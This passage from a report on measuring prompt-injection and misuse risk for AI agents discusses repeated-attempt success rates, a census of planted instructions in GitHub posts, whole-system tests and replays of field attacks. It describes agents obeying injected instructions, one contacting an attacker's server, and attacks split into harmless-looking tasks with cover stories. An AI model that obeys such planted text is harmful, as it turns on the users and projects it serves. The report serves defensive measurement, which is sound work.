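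The card therefore also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. When Opus 5 could reason before acting, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. Even Shade wasn't fully adaptive, because it had refined its attacks on earlier models.

Similar figures exist for two older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark at one, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 come from the February 2026 card and cover attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. The last column below shows the rates that the repetition formula would predict from the single-attempt rate.

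| Model and test | Success per try | Tries | Observed chance of at least one success | Chance if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, competition attacks | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
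| Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios | 27 of 40 scenarios |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances in every row. For Opus 4.5 it is nearly right at 10 tries but far too high at 100, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. That is reassuring about the typical scenario, but a low average can still include a few very vulnerable ones. An attacker who knew which 13 coding scenarios were vulnerable would succeed at about three times the average rate.

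Results also depend on what the agent is doing. Claude Mythos 5 followed 0.45% of the injections in Anthropic's coding test but 29.7% in its browser test. The two tests used different attacks, which may account for some of the difference, but a single injection rate for a model would still hide how much results vary between tests.

Software that checks incoming material for planted instructions cut the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. In the browser test, Anthropic combined this check with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and successes fell from 3.7% of attempts to none. But the attacker had only 10 tries in each of 129 scenarios, and about 2% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to 10 tries.

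Anthropic argues that these tests deliberately favor the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This argument is good for assistants that read private mailboxes but weaker for a public GitHub agent whose instructions anyone can read and test attacks against.

Models have improved quickly by these measures. In 2025, nearly every agent failed on most behaviours in the first competition's benchmark within 100 tries. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting that benchmark because its models scored almost perfectly. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with old kinds of attack, which is why Gray Swan keeps collecting new ones. Anthropic called Fable 5.1, released in September, its most robust model yet on the newer benchmark. Fable 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing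 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What tests of single requests leave out

A test that sends only openly malicious requests can't show whether a model is vulnerable to the methods GTG-1002 used, which were splitting an attack into smaller tasks and using a cover story. The test may even give a higher score to the model that is more vulnerable to them.

In one test in Anthropic's September card, for example, testers sent Claude Code 61 malicious requests, 10 times each, without the extra safeguards applied to customers' requests. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of them and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. But a separate audit found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't check, the kind of claim GTG-1002 used as its cover story, somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A buyer who compared only the refusal rates would choose Mythos 5.1 without seeing this weakness.

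The refusal rates also change over time. Opus 5 scored 89.0% in July and more than five points lower in September, a fall almost as large as the September gap between the two models. Anthropic attributes such changes to updates in the test.

Refusal tests also don't cover the use of stolen accounts like those Storm-2139 used. A company could test for this by giving testers a customer's key, with the customer's permission. Instead of a success rate, it would record how many hours its staff took to notice the unusual use, and whom they contacted.

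Listening tests measure whether people can hear that a voice is synthetic, but not whether someone like Moratti would call the ministry before sending money. Laboratory scores can also overstate how well defences work, as happened with the voice detectors that failed on newer recordings.

### One success per 17 million items

A laboratory success rate measures only how often an attack works once someone tries it. AIShellJack's planted instructions worked up to 84% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many developers will open a project that contains them. An estimate of how often attacks succeed in the field must multiply the success rate by the share of material that contains an attack.

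In the GitHub census, about one item in 3.3 million contained an attack, and GPT-5.6 Luna followed 19% of the attacks when Nakibly and Babo replayed them. Together, these rough figures imply about one successful attack per 17 million items read. At that rate, a project that received 100 new posts a day and had an agent like Luna read each one would have about one successful attack every 475 years.

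The other four models followed none of the 43 attacks, so they should do better still, though their true rate could be as high as about 7%, or one success per 50 million items. Attacks on Terra, one of those four, succeeded within 15 tries 30.4% of the time on Anthropic's benchmark.

The average is badly misleading for projects that attract attackers, such as Gemini's command-line tool and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 3 and 4 April 2026, someone posted two attacks to Codex's GitHub project. Judging by GitHub's numbering, the project received at most 60 issues and pull requests from the first attack through the second. When the researchers replayed the two attacks, Luna followed the instructions in both and in one case contacted the attacker's server. An agent like Luna reading all those posts would therefore have failed twice in 60 or fewer items.

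That window is an extreme choice because it begins and ends with an attack, and nobody has shown that the project's real agent obeyed either one. But attackers do seem to choose their targets. The 35 attacker accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old, so most were not throwaway accounts posting at random.

For a prominent project, the number of attacks it receives is a better starting point for estimating risk than the number of posts. If it receives 10 attacks a year and its agent has a 19% chance of following each one, the repetition formula gives an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The attacks may not be independent, particularly if one person writes several of them, but 88% is still far closer to the project's real risk than one in 17 million.

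The average also counts every successful attack equally. Tricking an agent into mislabeling a bug report wastes a few minutes, while an attack on Cline's agent could lead the attacker to the credentials for software with millions of users. The rare attacks that succeed against well-known projects could therefore account for most of the harm.

### Testing whole systems

Testers can narrow the gap by attacking the complete product, including its filters, permissions and monitoring. Anthropic ran its browser tests inside its own product, Claude Cowork. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a larger effort, a three-week public contest in which people try to plant instructions for agents running in the software that customers use. Reflection calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far, though it is one of the sponsors.

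Whole-system tests can reveal problems caused by how the parts interact. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. In the July coding tests, Opus 4.8 followed 7.03% of injections, compared with 0.56% for Opus 5. A safeguard against one kind of misuse could therefore leave the user with a model that is easier to manipulate. Anthropic's September injection tests included this switch, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed.

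Such tests are expensive, and a result may apply only until the next update. It can also be hard to tell which part of the system produced a result. AIShellJack found large differences between two editors running the same model but couldn't explain them. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by running the same attacks with and without its extra safeguards.

Testers also can't ethically steal customers' keys or frighten strangers with made-up hostage situations. They can simulate a fraud with volunteers, but people who know they are in a test may be more suspicious than usual. Contests pay people to attack, so their results don't show how many criminals would try the same attacks.

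### Reporting incidents

Incident reports could supply information that contests can't if they recorded how many targets the attacker tried, how many attacks succeeded, which part of the system failed and what harm followed. The reports on Storm-2139 and the Claude Code campaigns include some of these details, but none gives all the figures.

Companies have reasons to resist publishing detailed reports of misuse. Such reports may help victims sue or give other attackers ideas, and a company that looks hard for misuse will appear to have more of it than one that doesn't. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce these risks, but outsiders couldn't check the claims, which was the main complaint about Anthropic's first report on GTG-1002.

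Even complete reporting would cover only the attacks somebody noticed, and it would require agreement on what counts as an attack. Nakibly and Babo left out 11 harmless tests that were labelled as such. If they had also left out the six attacks that used security researchers' favourite services, their count would have been 14% lower.

Reports of successful attacks alone can't give a rate, either. The GitHub census could give one because the posts are public and the researchers could count them all. For private email, only companies such as Microsoft and Google could count how many messages their assistants read and how many contained planted instructions. They could publish those totals without revealing anyone's mail.

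### Replaying field attacks

Researchers can also collect real attacks and run them against current models in safe conditions. Nakibly and Babo gave each model every item twice, once with the hidden text and once without it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did what the attacker wanted when the hidden text was present and not when it was absent. This kept them from blaming the hidden text for something the model would have done anyway.

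Khodayari and colleagues did something similar with injections from web pages, and models rarely followed them. In their collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases, so a replay of thousands of web injections may test only a few dozen ideas. The repetition may be partly due to their search for known phrases.

A test that replays real attacks can include only those that researchers have found, and the most successful attacks may be the best hidden. The test also uses fixed attacks, while a real attacker could rewrite one that failed. Old attacks become easier to resist once developers have trained new models on them, so a good score may show only that a model resists old attacks.

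Other weaknesses of replays are easier to fix. Running each attack 100 times instead of once would show how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts, and using a project's published instructions would bring the test closer to the real agent. Projects could run these tests themselves before switching to a cheaper model.

Campaigns are much harder to replay than hidden messages. To repeat GTG-1002's operation, researchers would need the operators' software, Anthropic's logs and a realistic copy of a victim's network. They would also need someone to make the operators' decisions.
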